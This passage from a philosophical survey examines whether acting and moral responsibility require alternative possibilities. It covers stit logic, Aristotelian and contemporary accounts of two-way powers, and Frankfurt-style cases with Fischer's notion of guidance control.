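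The lamp example also shows that refraining from seeing to a result is different from preventing it. When Anna pulls right, she refrains from seeing to it that the lamp is on, but it still comes on if Ben pulls up. To prevent that, she would have to see to it that the lamp is off, [α]¬φ, and none of her choices does so.

The deliberative operator is contrastive in a full sense because it requires the agent to have an alternative, even though its negative condition, ◇¬φ, does not mention the agent. If φ holds on every history in Anna's actual choice but fails on some other history, that other history must belong to another of her choices. By making that choice, she would not have seen to it that φ. So anyone who deliberatively sees to something could have refrained from seeing to it, and an agent with only one choice never deliberatively sees to anything.

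"Anna can avoid it" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that she can refrain from seeing to it that φ, as the deliberative operator guarantees, or that she can prevent φ, as only ◇[α]¬φ guarantees. The two meanings are equivalent when each of her choices settles whether φ is true, as with the position of her own lever, because any choice that does not guarantee φ then guarantees ¬φ. They differ when the result also depends on other people or on chance.

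Stit logic cannot distinguish two separate powers from one power to do something or refrain. The woman humming over the washing-up and the singer coming in on the beat each have two groups of histories open to them. Their diagrams are identical, so anyone who thinks only the singer exercises a two-way power must explain the difference by how the agents choose rather than by which choices they have.

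### Which alternative does blame require?

In *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) uses stit logic to build a theory of blame and praise. He assumes the principle of alternative possibilities without arguing for it. Each kind of responsibility has a positive condition, that the agent causes φ or lets it happen, and a negative condition on what she could have done instead. The definition is [α]φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ for an agent who causes φ, and φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ for one who lets φ happen. Further definitions require that the agent acted knowingly and could have knowingly prevented φ, or that she also acted intentionally. His thesis gives the same definitions at greater length.

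Ramírez Abarca appeals to the ideas behind the deliberative operator, but his negative condition requires that the agent could have prevented φ. This is the strongest of the three grades, and stronger than the operator's own ◇¬φ. In the thesis he acknowledges the difference and calls his policy "leniency on blameworthy agents". He adopts it mainly because it makes the definitions fit together simply, since anyone responsible for causing φ is also responsible for letting it happen.

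One of Ramírez Abarca's own examples shows how lenient the policy is. He models a scene from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* in which the servant Smerdyakov can either leave or give a secret knock that will get Fyodor Karamazov to open his bedroom door. Fyodor's son Mitya can either leave or break in through the window. In the model, Fyodor comes to harm unless both men leave. Smerdyakov knocks, and Mitya leaves. The case has the same structure as the lamp example, with Smerdyakov in Anna's place and harm in place of light. When Ramírez Abarca introduces the scene, he observes that neither man could have prevented the harm, and he suggests that Smerdyakov could count as causally responsible for it. But under the definition he gives later in the thesis, Smerdyakov is not causally responsible, because that requires that he could have prevented the harm, and Mitya might have broken in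 even if Smerdyakov had left.

The same thing happens whenever two agents each do enough to bring about a result. If Anna pulls left and Ben pulls up, each sees to it that the lamp is on, and neither could have guaranteed that it was off. Ramírez Abarca points out that when an agent meets his definition, no other agent guarantees the result. This follows from independence. If Anna had a choice that guaranteed darkness, it would be compatible with whatever Ben was doing, so Ben could not have been guaranteeing light. Under this definition, then, if two poisoners each put a lethal dose in the same glass, neither is responsible for the death, though each can still be responsible for pouring the poison. Under a definition that applied to groups, the pair could be responsible for the death, since together they could have left the glass alone.

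Requiring only ◇¬φ, then, seems closer to ordinary judgement for people who act, but it would be far too weak for people who let things happen. Ramírez Abarca mentions φ ∧ ◇¬φ as a possible weaker definition of responsibility for an omission, but that formula does not refer to any agent. If it rained this morning and might not have, everyone would be responsible for the rain. The negative condition can be modest when an agent causes something, because the positive condition already connects her to it, whereas her power to prevent something is all that connects her to what she lets happen. Fischer and Ravizza's man on the beach fits this pattern, since he could not have saved the child and seems not to be responsible for failing to.

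The definition becomes even more lenient when knowledge is added to it. In another of Ramírez Abarca's examples, a gambler named Nikolai can bet on heads, bet on tails or forfeit. He forfeits, knowingly losing. None of his choices would have let him knowingly win, so under the definition he is not responsible for knowingly losing, even though he gave up a bet he might have won. Ramírez Abarca grants that some readers will object and invites them to replace the negative condition with a weaker one.

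### Ought, can and control

The same grades appear in discussions of the principle that "ought" implies "can", which holds that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) formalises ten versions of the principle. Several of them require an alternative as well as an ability, on the grounds that a duty nobody could breach is empty. Suppose two lifeguards are watching a swimmer in trouble. Either could save her alone, and she will drown only if both stay on the shore. The table shows whether one of the lifeguards meets the condition for having a duty to see to φ, where φ is "the swimmer survives".

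| If α ought to see to φ, then | Formula | True of one lifeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| α is able to see to φ | ◇[α]φ | Yes |
| φ could fail (violability) | ◇¬φ | Yes |
| α can refrain from seeing to φ (refrainability) | ◇[α]¬[α]φ | Yes |
| α is able to see to φ and φ could fail | ◇[α]φ ∧ ◇¬φ | Yes |
| α is able to see to φ and able to prevent φ (control) | ◇[α]φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ | No |

van Berkel and Lyon introduce refrainability as a stronger requirement than violability, because a gust of wind might undo what someone has a duty to do without any help from her. In their basic system, however, the two formulas are equivalent. On any history where φ fails, the agent is not seeing to it that φ, and with the Chellas operator this is enough for her to see to it that she does not. A footnote in the same paper mentions a related ambiguity in the philosopher Michael Stocker's claim that people act freely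 only if they are also able not to do the act. If "able not to do it" means being able to refrain, Stocker's requirement is the one in the fourth row of the table. If it means being able to bring about the opposite, it is the control requirement.

A proof in stit logic can establish that these requirements differ and which are stronger, but not that duty or blame needs a particular one. Van Berkel and Lyon can derive the control version because they define a special kind of obligation that already includes the agent's ability to bring about the opposite. They acknowledge that this may look ad hoc and say they do not aim to decide which version is correct. Ramírez Abarca's theory likewise requires an alternative because he starts from the principle of alternative possibilities.

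The lifeguard case does give a moral reason against the control version, which van Berkel and Lyon themselves call perhaps too strong. Neither lifeguard can ensure that the swimmer drowns, because the other might rescue her. So on the control version, neither has a duty to see to it that she survives. Adding a second capable rescuer removes the duty that the first would have had alone.

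## Is every action the exercise of a power to act or refrain?

In Book IX of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle contrasts medicine, which a physician can use to heal a patient or to harm one, with the heat of a fire, which can only heat things. Several philosophers have since argued that all action is the exercise of a two-way power to act or refrain. If they are right, acting always involves an alternative, even if having an ability does not.

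### Healing, harming and doing neither

Aristotle explains the difference between medicine and fire by what the physician knows. Medicine depends on an account of what health is, and someone who has that account also knows what it is to lack health. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (Campbell, 2026) illustrates this with an ancient definition of health as the due measure of hot and wet elements in a living body. Disease is then a lack of due measure, so a physician who understands the balance knows both how to restore it and how to upset it.

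When fire is close to wax and nothing interferes, the wax gets hot. If a skill of this kind, such as medicine, worked the same way, a physician who met a patient would make him healthy and ill at the same time, which is impossible. Aristotle concludes that something besides the skill must determine which result occurs, and he calls it desire or choice.

Two-way theorists have found an early account of voluntary action in Aristotle, but two papers published in 2026 reject that reading. Frost argues that Aristotle's two-way powers consist in systematic knowledge and have little to do with freedom, and that Aristotle treats voluntary action as a different topic. Campbell argues that the physician's skill manifests in contemplating health or disease, not in healing and harming. On his reading, the physician heals or harms somebody only when desire works together with this knowledge.

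Campbell also examines the passages that two-way theorists cite. In *Agency and Two-way Powers*, Alvarez quotes a remark from the *Nicomachean Ethics* that whenever acting is in our power, so is not acting. Campbell points out that the Greek phrase translated as "in our power" means "up to us" and is unrelated to Aristotle's word for a power. The remark is part of an argument that vice is up to us just as virtue is. That argument requires that people cause both what they do and what they omit, but not that a single power accounts for both.

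In *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, Steward (2020) relies on the passage about desire and choice. The standard English translation refers to "the animal" that does whatever it desires decisively, and she takes this as some evidence that Aristotle had in mind powers that other animals share. Campbell replies that the Greek sentence has no word for "animal" and that the context is about people with rational powers. In *Two kinds of two-way powers*, Steward argues that Aristotle's texts contain more than one important distinction of this kind. Her view of action could still be correct even if Aristotle never held it.

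The dispute over Aristotle shows that the phrase "two-way" is ambiguous. Healing and harming are contraries, and a physician who goes home does neither. A power to heal or harm therefore differs from a power to heal or refrain from healing. The *Introduction* to the journal issue containing both 2026 papers describes another tradition, which began in late antiquity and treated the will as a two-way power to make choices. The medieval philosopher John Duns Scotus held that the will can perform an act, perform its opposite or not act at all.

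Medieval philosophers disagreed about whether the will must follow a person's final judgement of what is best. Suppose Peter, out of fear, concludes that it would be best to deny Christ. Intellectualists thought he must then choose to do so, whereas voluntarists such as Scotus thought he could still choose not to. Today's two-way theorists face a similar question about whether a person's desires and reasons leave open what she will do.

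### Acting, refraining and what is held fixed

Alvarez introduces two-way powers by comparing hearing with cooking. If a sound is loud enough, nothing interferes and a woman's ears work, she will hear it. But if she knows how to make an omelette and has eggs, a pan and free hands, she may still not make one, because whether she uses that ability is up to her. For Alvarez, human agency is the exercise of two-way causal powers, which people can exercise by refraining as well as by acting. Someone who shows disapproval by deliberately not greeting an acquaintance is exercising agency. Her decision need not be an earlier event in her mind, since it may consist in her not greeting him.

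Alvarez's account also allows for unintentional action. In one example, someone deliberately presses a button without knowing that this will start a war. Because she doesn't know this, she has no two-way power to start a war, but she starts one by exercising her two-way power to press the button. So not everything people do is itself the exercise of a two-way power, though on Alvarez's view they do all of it by exercising one.

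Steward agrees that it is up to the agent whether to act, but thinks that people exercise the power of agency only by acting. A singer who keeps quiet is not exercising her power to sing. Steward calls the power two-way because the singer can either exercise it or leave it unexercised when all the conditions for singing are in place. This doesn't require the singer to deliberate, and Steward thinks that many animals, including some that are not rational, also have two-way powers.

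Steward's version is unary in how the power is exercised but contrastive in what having it requires. Whenever someone exercises her power to sing, she sings, and we can describe what she does without mentioning silence. But she has this two-way power at a given moment only if she could also leave it unexercised then. Steward holds that the singing is the singer's own action only because she need not have sung. Alvarez's version is also contrastive in how the power is exercised, since acting and refraining are two ways of using the same power. The philosopher Vanessa Carr suspects that this difference is only a matter of labels, because both writers agree that it is up to the agent whether she acts or refrains.

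A more important difference is how much each theorist holds fixed. Steward requires that the singer could either act or refrain under the exact conditions of that moment, including the singer's state of mind. Alvarez requires an ability and an opportunity to act, and an ability and an opportunity to refrain. She treats an ability as a kind of know-how that people keep when they are not using it, and an opportunity as something external. Alternatives in Alvarez's sense are therefore much easier to have than alternatives in Steward's, and only Steward is committed to the view that determinism would rule out action.

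Alvarez and Steward both deny that a two-way power is just a pair of one-way powers. Alvarez's argument resembles Aristotle's. A one-way power has to manifest itself whenever its conditions are met. If a woman's abilities to cook and not to cook were one-way powers, and she had the opportunity to do either, she would have to cook and not cook at the same time, which is impossible. Steward argues in the same way about standing up and sitting down.

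The argument works only if the conditions for both powers are met at the same moment. Someone who believes only in one-way powers can deny that this ever happens, because one of the conditions for standing up is wanting to stand up more than anything else. Steward acknowledges that compatibilists, who think that we could have free will even if determinism were true, would say something like this. She suggests that when we say a woman wanted to stand up, we may just mean that she stood up voluntarily, in which case the desire is not a further condition. This is plausible for someone who gets up without thinking about it, but less so for someone who has wanted to leave a dull party for an hour before she stands up.

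### Frost's dilemma

In a paper from 2019, Frost argued that it is hard to say what makes a two-way power a distinct kind of power at all. Steward quotes his argument, which has the following steps:

1. What a power is depends at least partly on what it is a power to do.
2. The two manifestations of a supposed two-way power either fall under a single, unified description or they do not.
3. If they do, the power is really a one-way power to do whatever fits that description.
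4. If they do not, there are at best two one-way powers, one for each manifestation.
5. Either way, two-way powers cannot distinguish free agents from everything else.

The third step relies on the point that every power can manifest in trivially different ways. A man can cry on any day of the week, but that does not give him a seven-way power to cry. Similarly, refraining may be a special kind of acting, so that a supposed power to act or refrain is only a power to act. The fourth step applies if acting and refraining have nothing in common. In that case, the man has a power to cry and a separate power to refrain from crying. Having both may matter for his freedom, but we can say so without a special category of powers.

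Frost's own solution is to reject a principle he calls Canonicalism, that anyone exercising a power is doing what it is properly a power to do. This lets us say that medicine is properly a power to heal and that a physician who uses it to poison someone is still exercising that power. The same knowledge explains how she can do either. In his 2026 paper, Frost calls Aristotle's view the best in Western philosophy because it is the only one on which neither contrary exercise is accidental to the power.

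Steward doubts that Frost's solution applies to much besides medicine. Medicine has a fairly clear goal, health, which has an opposite, but it is hard to say what the opposite would be for knowledge of French or chemistry. Someone can speak French to deceive, but that isn't the opposite of speaking French. Steward also wants an account that covers animals that lack this kind of knowledge. If Frost is right that Aristotle's two-way powers have little to do with freedom, it is not surprising that they are of limited use in a general theory of action.

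Steward accepts that agency has only one kind of manifestation, namely acting, but denies that this makes it a one-way power. Unlike crying on Monday, which is a way of crying, keeping quiet is not a way of singing. The power is two-way because of negation, since a singer with the chance to sing will either sing or not. Frost has suggested that "two-way" is misleading and that "active power", the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid's term, is better. But if Steward is right that agents have such a power, acting requires an alternative, whatever the power is called.

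Steward also questions the first step of the dilemma. A doctor and a drug can both cure malaria, but she doubts that they have the same power just because we use the word "cure" for both. She suspects that the doctor's power is two-way and the drug's is one-way, and she uses a similar distinction to answer Frankfurt.

### Choices and chance events

Frost's dilemma leaves another problem for Steward, because things other than agents may also behave in either of two ways in the same conditions. Physicists widely accept that nothing settles in advance whether a radium atom will emit a particle at a particular moment. The atom therefore has a two-way power if such a power is just one that may or may not manifest itself in the same conditions.

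Steward accepted this result in a 2012 book but now thinks it was a mistake. She grants that radium has a general power to emit particles, but denies that it has the power at three o'clock to emit one at three o'clock, even if it happens to do so. She contrasts it with a bowl of water, which has the power to dissolve salt at three o'clock because it would start to do so if somebody put salt in it then. Nobody can make radium emit a particle at three o'clock, so when it does, the atom is taking part in a chance event, not exercising a power to act at that time.

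The comparison with water may not help Steward as much as she needs. Water has a power at three o'clock because the right circumstances would trigger it. But on Steward's view, no circumstances trigger a woman's singing, since the woman could keep quiet in exactly the same circumstances. If having a power at a particular time requires a reliable trigger, the singer seems to lack the power too. Steward can reply that it is up to the singer whether she sings and not up to the atom whether it emits a particle. That is surely true, but it is the difference Steward wanted the notion of a two-way power to explain.

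Van Miltenburg and Ometto (2018), in *Free Will and Mental Powers*, argue that a power to act must be rational as well as two-way. They reject a proposal by Stephen Mumford and Rani Anjum, who hold that powers only ever tend towards their manifestations. A radiator tends to heat a room, for example, but an open window may prevent it. Mumford and Anjum infer that every exercise of a power, including every human action, has an alternative. Van Miltenburg and Ometto reply that this makes alternatives too common to explain free will. We can always conceive of something interfering with a rolling ball, but the ball has no real alternative if nothing is close enough to stop it.

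Their own view is that the power to act, unlike other powers, has no typical manifestation. Radium's power to decay is a power to do one particular thing, whereas someone who can act may write a letter, boil an egg or sit still. What the power is directed at becomes definite only when the person exercises it, and they think this is a feature of the ability to reason. Their proposal distinguishes people from radium more clearly than the bare idea that things might go either way, but it would also exclude many of the animals that Steward counts as agents.

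A rational agent with both options open may still not be exercising a two-way power when she acts. In an example of Carr's, someone has the power to wrinkle her nose at a particular moment and the power to refrain, and simply finds herself wrinkling it. Like the woman who finds herself humming over the washing-up, she did not choose to do this instead of refraining. Carr thinks she would be exercising a two-way power only if she chose between the two, as she would if she wrinkled her nose to show disgust. She could make that choice simply by wrinkling her nose, without a separate mental act beforehand.

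Steward might not draw the line in the same place. She says that an action can be up to the agent in a weak sense that requires no conscious decision, so she might count the spontaneous wrinkle as an action if the woman could have kept her face still. Alvarez seems closer to Carr, explaining "up to us" by saying that we determine through our choice whether we act. If Carr's standard applies to all action, it excludes much of what people do without thinking. A two-way theorist who adopts the weaker standard has to explain how the wrinkle differs from a twitch that might not have happened.

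### Can a two-way power be a causal power?

Alvarez calls the two-way power causal because acting usually consists in making something happen. A woman who raises her arm, for instance, causes it to rise. The philosopher Thomas Pink argues that two-way powers cannot be causal if they are incompatible with determinism. The *Introduction* to the 2026 issue explains that, in his view, a free agent contingently determines the result of her action. She determines that her arm rises, but nothing about her or her circumstances guarantees that she will do so.

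A free agent is supposed to determine a result that she might not have determined, and Pink thinks that no cause works this way. Some causes determine their effects, as when a heavy enough weight breaks a thread, but then it isn't left open whether they will. Others only make their effects more likely, and so don't determine them. Pink concludes that a free agent doesn't determine the result by causing it.

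Carr agrees that causes cannot contingently determine anything, but she argues that nothing else can either. To determine a result is to guarantee it. If the agent and everything about her leave it open whether her arm will rise, she doesn't guarantee that it will. If something about her guarantees it, she does not determine it contingently. Calling the determination non-causal does not avoid this difficulty.

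Carr's solution is that an agent determines the results of her basic actions non-contingently but not causally. If a woman is raising her arm, that guarantees that her arm rises. But the raising is not an earlier event that causes the rising, because the rising is part of the raising, or constitutes it, or is the same event. Similarly, a chess move that traps the king guarantees checkmate without causing it, because making that move in that position is giving checkmate. This does not imply determinism, because nothing before the action has to guarantee that the woman will raise her arm.

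Carr's account explains how an action guarantees its result, but the original puzzle was how the agent settles whether to act. If a woman is raising her arm, her arm goes up. Whether she raises it is still open until she does, and the account does not explain how her raising it differs from an event that just happens. Carr would say the difference is that she chooses. The account also fits bodily movements better than their effects on other things. If the trigger jams, someone can move her finger without firing the gun, so moving her finger does not guarantee the shot.

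Compatibilists have less trouble here. They can say that the woman's strongest desire caused her arm to rise and that, because the desire was hers, she made it rise. The power can then be causal, but it is two-way only if we set aside some facts about the woman, such as which desire was strongest.

In *Two-Way Powers as Derivative Powers*, Buckareff objects to treating two-way powers as basic, partly because of how such accounts handle reasons. On the accounts he criticises, someone deciding between two jobs can choose either one even if her reasons favour one of them, and her reasons would be the same whichever she chose. He argues that these accounts do not adequately explain how her reasons account for her choice. According to the *Introduction*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Christian August Crusius held that reasons are necessary but not sufficient for a choice, and that the agent's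 "active embrace" of an option supplies the rest. This would help to explain how people choose between equally good options, but it leaves part of the choice without a reason.

Buckareff also worries about what sort of thing would have such a power. Most defenders of two-way powers regard them as strongly emergent, meaning they add something new to what the powers of a person's parts can do together. He argues that accepting them commits us to substance dualism, the view that mind and body are distinct things. Steward might reply that living things could have new kinds of power without having minds distinct from their bodies. She suggests that life may have introduced a kind of power that no inanimate thing has.

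Buckareff proposes that two-way powers are derivative, meaning that a complex thing has them because of how the powers of its parts fit together. Even an ordinary one-way power can have different results in different conditions. For example, a ball's roundness makes it roll on a hard floor but leave a dent in a soft one. If Buckareff is right, people can truly say that they have a two-way power when they decide what to do, but ordinary powers make this true. This view comes close to accepting the fourth step of Frost's dilemma, and it removes much of the reason to expect a two-way power behind every action. Buckareff thinks the idea of a two-way power applies most naturally to decisions, and he doubts that all intentional action involves an irreducible one.

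### Acts that people seem unable to hold back

A unary theorist of action can say that people perform many actions without having an alternative. On this view, whether something counts as an action depends on how the agent produced it, for example on whether the agent was aware of what they were doing and was guiding it towards a goal. Agents may usually have an alternative, but having one is not part of what acting is. Habits, spontaneous reactions and compulsions seem to support this view, though to different degrees.

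Habitual actions are the easiest for two-way theorists to explain. Suppose a man walks home from the station by his usual route while thinking about something else. He doesn't consider another route, but Steward requires only that he could have turned left or stopped, and nothing about an ordinary habit suggests that he couldn't.

Reflexes and spontaneous expressions of emotion are harder cases. Alvarez attributes the kick that follows a tap on the knee to what she calls a sub-personal system, a part of the person rather than the person herself. She places smiling, ducking and cowering on a continuum, where they are more like a person's own actions the more that person can suppress or control them. She treats sleepwalking similarly because sleepwalkers are not fully aware of what they are doing, even when they behave in complicated and apparently purposeful ways.

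These replies risk being circular. If we refuse to call something a person's action because she couldn't suppress it, then it is true by definition that people can suppress all their actions. The appeal to awareness avoids this problem in the sleepwalker's case, since we can often tell whether he is aware of what he is doing without asking whether he could stop. But it doesn't help with a mourner who bursts out laughing at a funeral and is painfully aware of it. Alvarez could say that the laughter happens to the mourner and that hurrying out of the chapel is her action. This seems reasonable, so spontaneous reactions do not settle the matter in favour of the unary account.

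Alvarez deals with threats, addiction and compulsion in the opposite way. She accepts that people act in these cases but argues that they could have refrained, however hard or unattractive that would have been. Addicts sometimes quit abruptly. People with obsessive compulsions often plan carefully and stop when circumstances require it. Behavioural therapy gradually gets them used to refraining, and Alvarez asks how it could begin if they were unable to refrain.

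These facts show that many people with addictions and compulsions can sometimes refrain, but not that all of them could have refrained every time they gave in. Alvarez points out that we have no way to measure how much someone can resist apart from whether she does resist. That makes it just as hard to prove that an addict could have refrained as to prove that she could not.

Extreme pain raises the same problem more sharply. Alvarez considers the suggestion that there are levels of pain nobody can endure. If so, she says, this shows that people always choose to end such pain, not that they lack the ability to choose otherwise. But she also says the criterion for having an ability is, very roughly, repeated success. If everyone who tried to hold out against a certain level of pain failed, nobody would meet that criterion for the ability to hold out. She could reply that a prisoner under torture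 has the general ability to keep silent and that no one is moving his lips for him. That gives him an alternative in her sense, but not the specific ability to keep silent under that pain.

Alvarez gives a similar example of a mother who runs into a burning house to save her children and seems unable to hold back. Alvarez says the mother would have stayed outside if someone had told her that going in would put the children in more danger. Alvarez takes this to show that the mother had the ability and the opportunity to stay outside all along, and lacked only a motive. But Lehrer's man with the bowl of red sweets might also take one if the stakes were high enough, and we would hesitate to infer that he can take one when little is at stake. What people would do with different motives is better evidence of their general abilities than of whether they could have done something else with the motives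 they had.

Moral conviction is a better case for Alvarez. According to tradition, Martin Luther said "Here I stand, I can do no other" when the authorities told him to take back his writings. Alvarez notes that witnesses did not record these words and that he seems instead to have said that he could not and would not recant, because going against conscience was neither safe nor right. She compares him with a relative who says she can't put you up for the night. In both cases, "can't" means that the speaker finds the alternative unacceptable. Luther knew how to recant and had the opportunity, so it is natural to say he refused.

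Alvarez extends this approach to Locke's man in the locked room. She argues that his agency lies in choosing to stay, which he could have avoided by trying the door, and treats his staying as a manifestation of that choice. This preserves an alternative to his choice, but not to his staying. A unary theorist can then raise the case of a man who could not have chosen otherwise either.

A compulsive thief might be such a man. Suppose he waits until the shop assistant turns away, hides a watch in his sleeve and walks slowly to the door. Alvarez would treat his care as evidence that he could have left the watch where it was. His care certainly suggests that he could have taken it a minute later, or put it in his pocket. If a guard had appeared, he might have put it back. But this doesn't show that he could have left it alone when nobody was watching. If he couldn't have left it alone then, Steward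 would have to say that taking the watch was not an action of his, though he might still have had a choice about how and when to take it. The unary theorist can say that taking the watch was his action because he planned it, whether or not he could have walked away.

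## Can someone be responsible for what they could not have avoided?

Suppose the thief in that example could not have left the watch alone. Even if taking it was his action, he may not deserve blame, and according to the principle of alternative possibilities he does not. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued that this principle is false. Because many people would excuse a compulsive thief, Frankfurt instead imagined a man who acts for his own reasons, as he would on any other day, but cannot avoid the act.

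### Jones and Black

Frankfurt begins with threats, because the principle seems to explain why they excuse people. Suppose Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear, he is not responsible. But if he is ready to give in to the threat and still acts purely on his earlier decision, he seems just as responsible as he would have been without the threat. Frankfurt concludes that a threat excuses people when it leads them to act, and not merely because it rules out everything else.

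A defender of the principle can object that Jones could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a hidden backup. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If it becomes clear that Jones will decide to do something else, Black will make him decide to perform the act, and perform it. Readers may choose any method for Black, such as a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with the brain, so long as it rules out doing otherwise in whatever sense they think matters. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

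Locke's man could at least have decided to leave and tried the door. Black would prevent even the decision, so a defender of the principle cannot fall back on that. Cova (2014), in *Frankfurt-Style Cases User Manual*, reconstructs the argument by comparing the story with one that leaves Black out:

1. Without Black, Jones is responsible for what he does.
2. Black's presence makes no difference to Jones's responsibility, because Black never intervenes.
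3. So Jones is responsible even with Black in the background.
4. With Black in the background, Jones could not have done otherwise.
5. So people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise.

Frankfurt supports the second step by pointing out that if we took Black out of the story, Jones would do the same thing for the same reasons. Since Black's presence doesn't help to explain the act, it seems arbitrary to count it when we judge Jones. "I couldn't help it" is normally a good excuse because we assume that it explains what the speaker did. Frankfurt instead proposes that people have an excuse if they acted only because they could not do otherwise. The word "only" matters because Frankfurt thinks someone may well be responsible if he acted partly because the act was unavoidable and partly because he really wanted to.

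Neil Levy doubts the second step. In an example that Cova reports, a strong swimmer called Jillian sees a child drowning and decides not to help. She has a phobia of deep water, more severe than she realises, and would have panicked if she had tried. So she is to blame for not trying, but not for the death. Now suppose that a neurosurgeon has secretly implanted a chip in her brain and would have used it to calm her if she had decided to swim out. She then seems responsible for the death, although the surgeon did nothing. If a surgeon who does nothing can add to someone's responsibility, perhaps Black can reduce it without doing anything either. Cova answers that the surgeon changes what Jillian fails to do, since with his help she would have saved the child, whereas Jones does the same thing with or without Black. This seems right for acts such as voting or stealing, but it suggests that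 failures to act need separate treatment.

### Could Jones at least have twitched?

Black needs some way of telling what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggests in a footnote that Jones's face has always twitched before he decided one way and never before he decided the other. Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, gives a more detailed version. Jones is in a polling booth, choosing between Gore and Bush, and Black has put a device in his brain. Jones's brain shows one pattern if he is about to choose Gore and another if he is about to choose Bush. If the device detects the Bush pattern, it makes him choose and vote for Gore. Jones chooses Gore on his own, so the device does nothing.

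So something else could have happened, because Jones's brain could have shown the other pattern. Fischer calls this a "flicker of freedom" and grants that every case with a prior sign contains one. But he thinks it is too slight to matter, since a pattern in the brain is no more voluntary than a blush. Suppose Jones had no alternatives at all and, as the principle implies, was therefore not responsible for his vote. Now add a single alternative, in which his brain shows the other pattern and a device makes him vote for Gore. He does not vote freely in that alternative, so it is hard to see how adding it could make him responsible for his actual vote, and Fischer compares the idea that it could to alchemy.

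Philosophers now usually express this demand by saying that an alternative must be robust. As Steward explains it, an alternative is robust if the agent could have taken it freely and would then have avoided responsibility for what she did. Several defenders of alternatives have tried to show that Jones has a better alternative than a twitch. Michael McKenna argues that Jones controls whether he is the author of his vote, since he would not be if the device took over. Keith Wyma compares Jones to a boy riding a bicycle while his father runs alongside, ready to steady him. The boy could not have fallen, but he could have wobbled enough to need his father's help, and because he didn't, the ride was his own achievement. Michael Otsuka proposes that people are blameworthy only if they could instead have behaved entirely blamelessly.

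Fischer replies that if the device had taken over, Jones would have avoided responsibility only by accident, since Jones knows nothing about the device and could not have set it off in order to escape blame. This reply works well when the trigger is an involuntary pattern. It works less well if the trigger is Jones starting to decide to vote for Bush, because that is at least the beginning of a choice. Someone who starts to make the right choice and is then overridden has done something to his credit, even if he has never heard of Black. The example therefore works best if the trigger comes before Jones does anything voluntary, but then Black needs to know how firmly the trigger is connected to the choice.

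### How does the backup know when to act?

Robert Kane and David Widerker turned this question into a dilemma. If the sign guarantees the choice, then something that happened before Jones chose Gore settled that he would. Assuming that Jones is responsible would then beg the question against people who think determinism rules out responsibility. If the sign is reliable but doesn't guarantee the choice, Jones could have shown the sign for Gore and still chosen Bush, and Black would have been too late to stop him. Jones would then have had an ordinary alternative.

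Frankfurt had partly anticipated the worry. He said that the earlier and later phases of a decision are causally connected, and that the earlier phases need not have been determined by anything before them. But if the earlier phase guarantees the later one, any alternative Jones had was open to him before the sign appeared. We would then need to know whether he was already acting at that stage or whether something was only happening to him.

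The dilemma has little force against compatibilists, who don't think that a prior cause removes responsibility. Fischer has also answered the part of it that concerns determinism. On his view, Frankfurt's argument need only show that Black's presence isn't what would excuse Jones, without assuming that Jones is responsible if something determined his choice. If determinism does excuse him, it must be for some reason other than his lack of alternatives. An earlier paper, *Responsibility and Control* (1982), argued that people who think determinism rules out responsibility can accept Frankfurt's main point. Not all compatibilists find Frankfurt's stories helpful. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends compatibilism but argues that nobody who starts from the commonsense principle should give it up because of these stories.

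In 1998 Alfred Mele and David Robb tried to avoid the dilemma with a case that needs no sign. Bob is considering whether to steal Ann's car. Black starts a process in Bob's brain, outside his awareness, that at a particular moment will make him decide to steal it, unless he makes that decision on his own at the same moment. The process continues whatever Bob is thinking, so Black doesn't need to predict anything. Bob's own deliberation is not deterministic. When the moment comes, he decides on his own to steal the car, and his decision pre-empts the one the process would have produced.

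Critics have questioned whether the two processes can fit together in this way, since Bob's decision may seem already settled if Black's process has blocked every contrary decision by the time he decides. Mele and Robb can reply that it was still open whether Bob would make the decision himself or the process would cause it. That removes the sign but leaves another small alternative, since Bob might have gone on thinking for a moment longer. This alternative looks more robust than a twitch if he could have held back because he saw that stealing was wrong, but not if he could only have been a little slower.

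### Steward's reply

Steward accepts that Frankfurt refuted the principle as he stated it, and she is sympathetic to the idea that fair blame doesn't depend on alternatives. She still thinks Jones had an alternative simply because he acted, since on her view acting always involves a two-way power. This alternative need not be one that would have excused him. If Black had intervened, Jones's brain and body would have gone through the motions of deciding and voting, but he would not have been the agent of either. So when Jones voted, he used a power he could have left unused. Steward suggests replacing the principle Frankfurt attacked with the principle that people are responsible for what they do only if they exercise a two-way power in doing it.

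This avoids Fischer's comparison with alchemy, because the unused power is only supposed to make the vote Jones's own, not to make him blameworthy. The reply also applies to Bob, since a decision produced by Black's process would not have been Bob's action. Steward admits that it is hard to say what the alternative is. It can't be choosing to refrain, because Black might prevent any such choice. She says only that Jones need not have exercised his power of agency as he did.

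Steward's reply assumes that nobody can be made to perform an action they cannot avoid. This is plausible for some of Black's methods. A man who gives in to a threat does act, but he could have refused. If Black controls the man's nerves directly, he cannot refuse, but he arguably doesn't act either. Frankfurt needs a method that makes refusal impossible while leaving Jones an agent. Hypnosis or an overwhelming urge might do this, but two-way theorists and unary theorists disagree about whether people act when such an urge moves them. Steward's reply is therefore only as strong as the case that every action involves a two-way power.

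### Control without an alternative

Even if Frankfurt is right, we still need to know what makes Jones responsible. The best-developed answer is Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of guidance control. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer explains the idea with a car that has dual controls. A learner steers the car to the right. If she had shown any sign of steering elsewhere, the instructor would have taken over and sent it to the right anyway. The learner has guidance control because she is the one who steers, but she lacks regulative control because she couldn't have made the car go any other way.

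The backup may also be part of the agent's psychology. In another of Fischer's cases, Matthew sees a child struggling in the sea, deliberates quickly, jumps in and saves the child. He never thinks of walking on. If he had, an irresistible feeling of guilt would have made him jump in. Matthew seems to deserve praise, since he would have acted the same way without any tendency to guilt.

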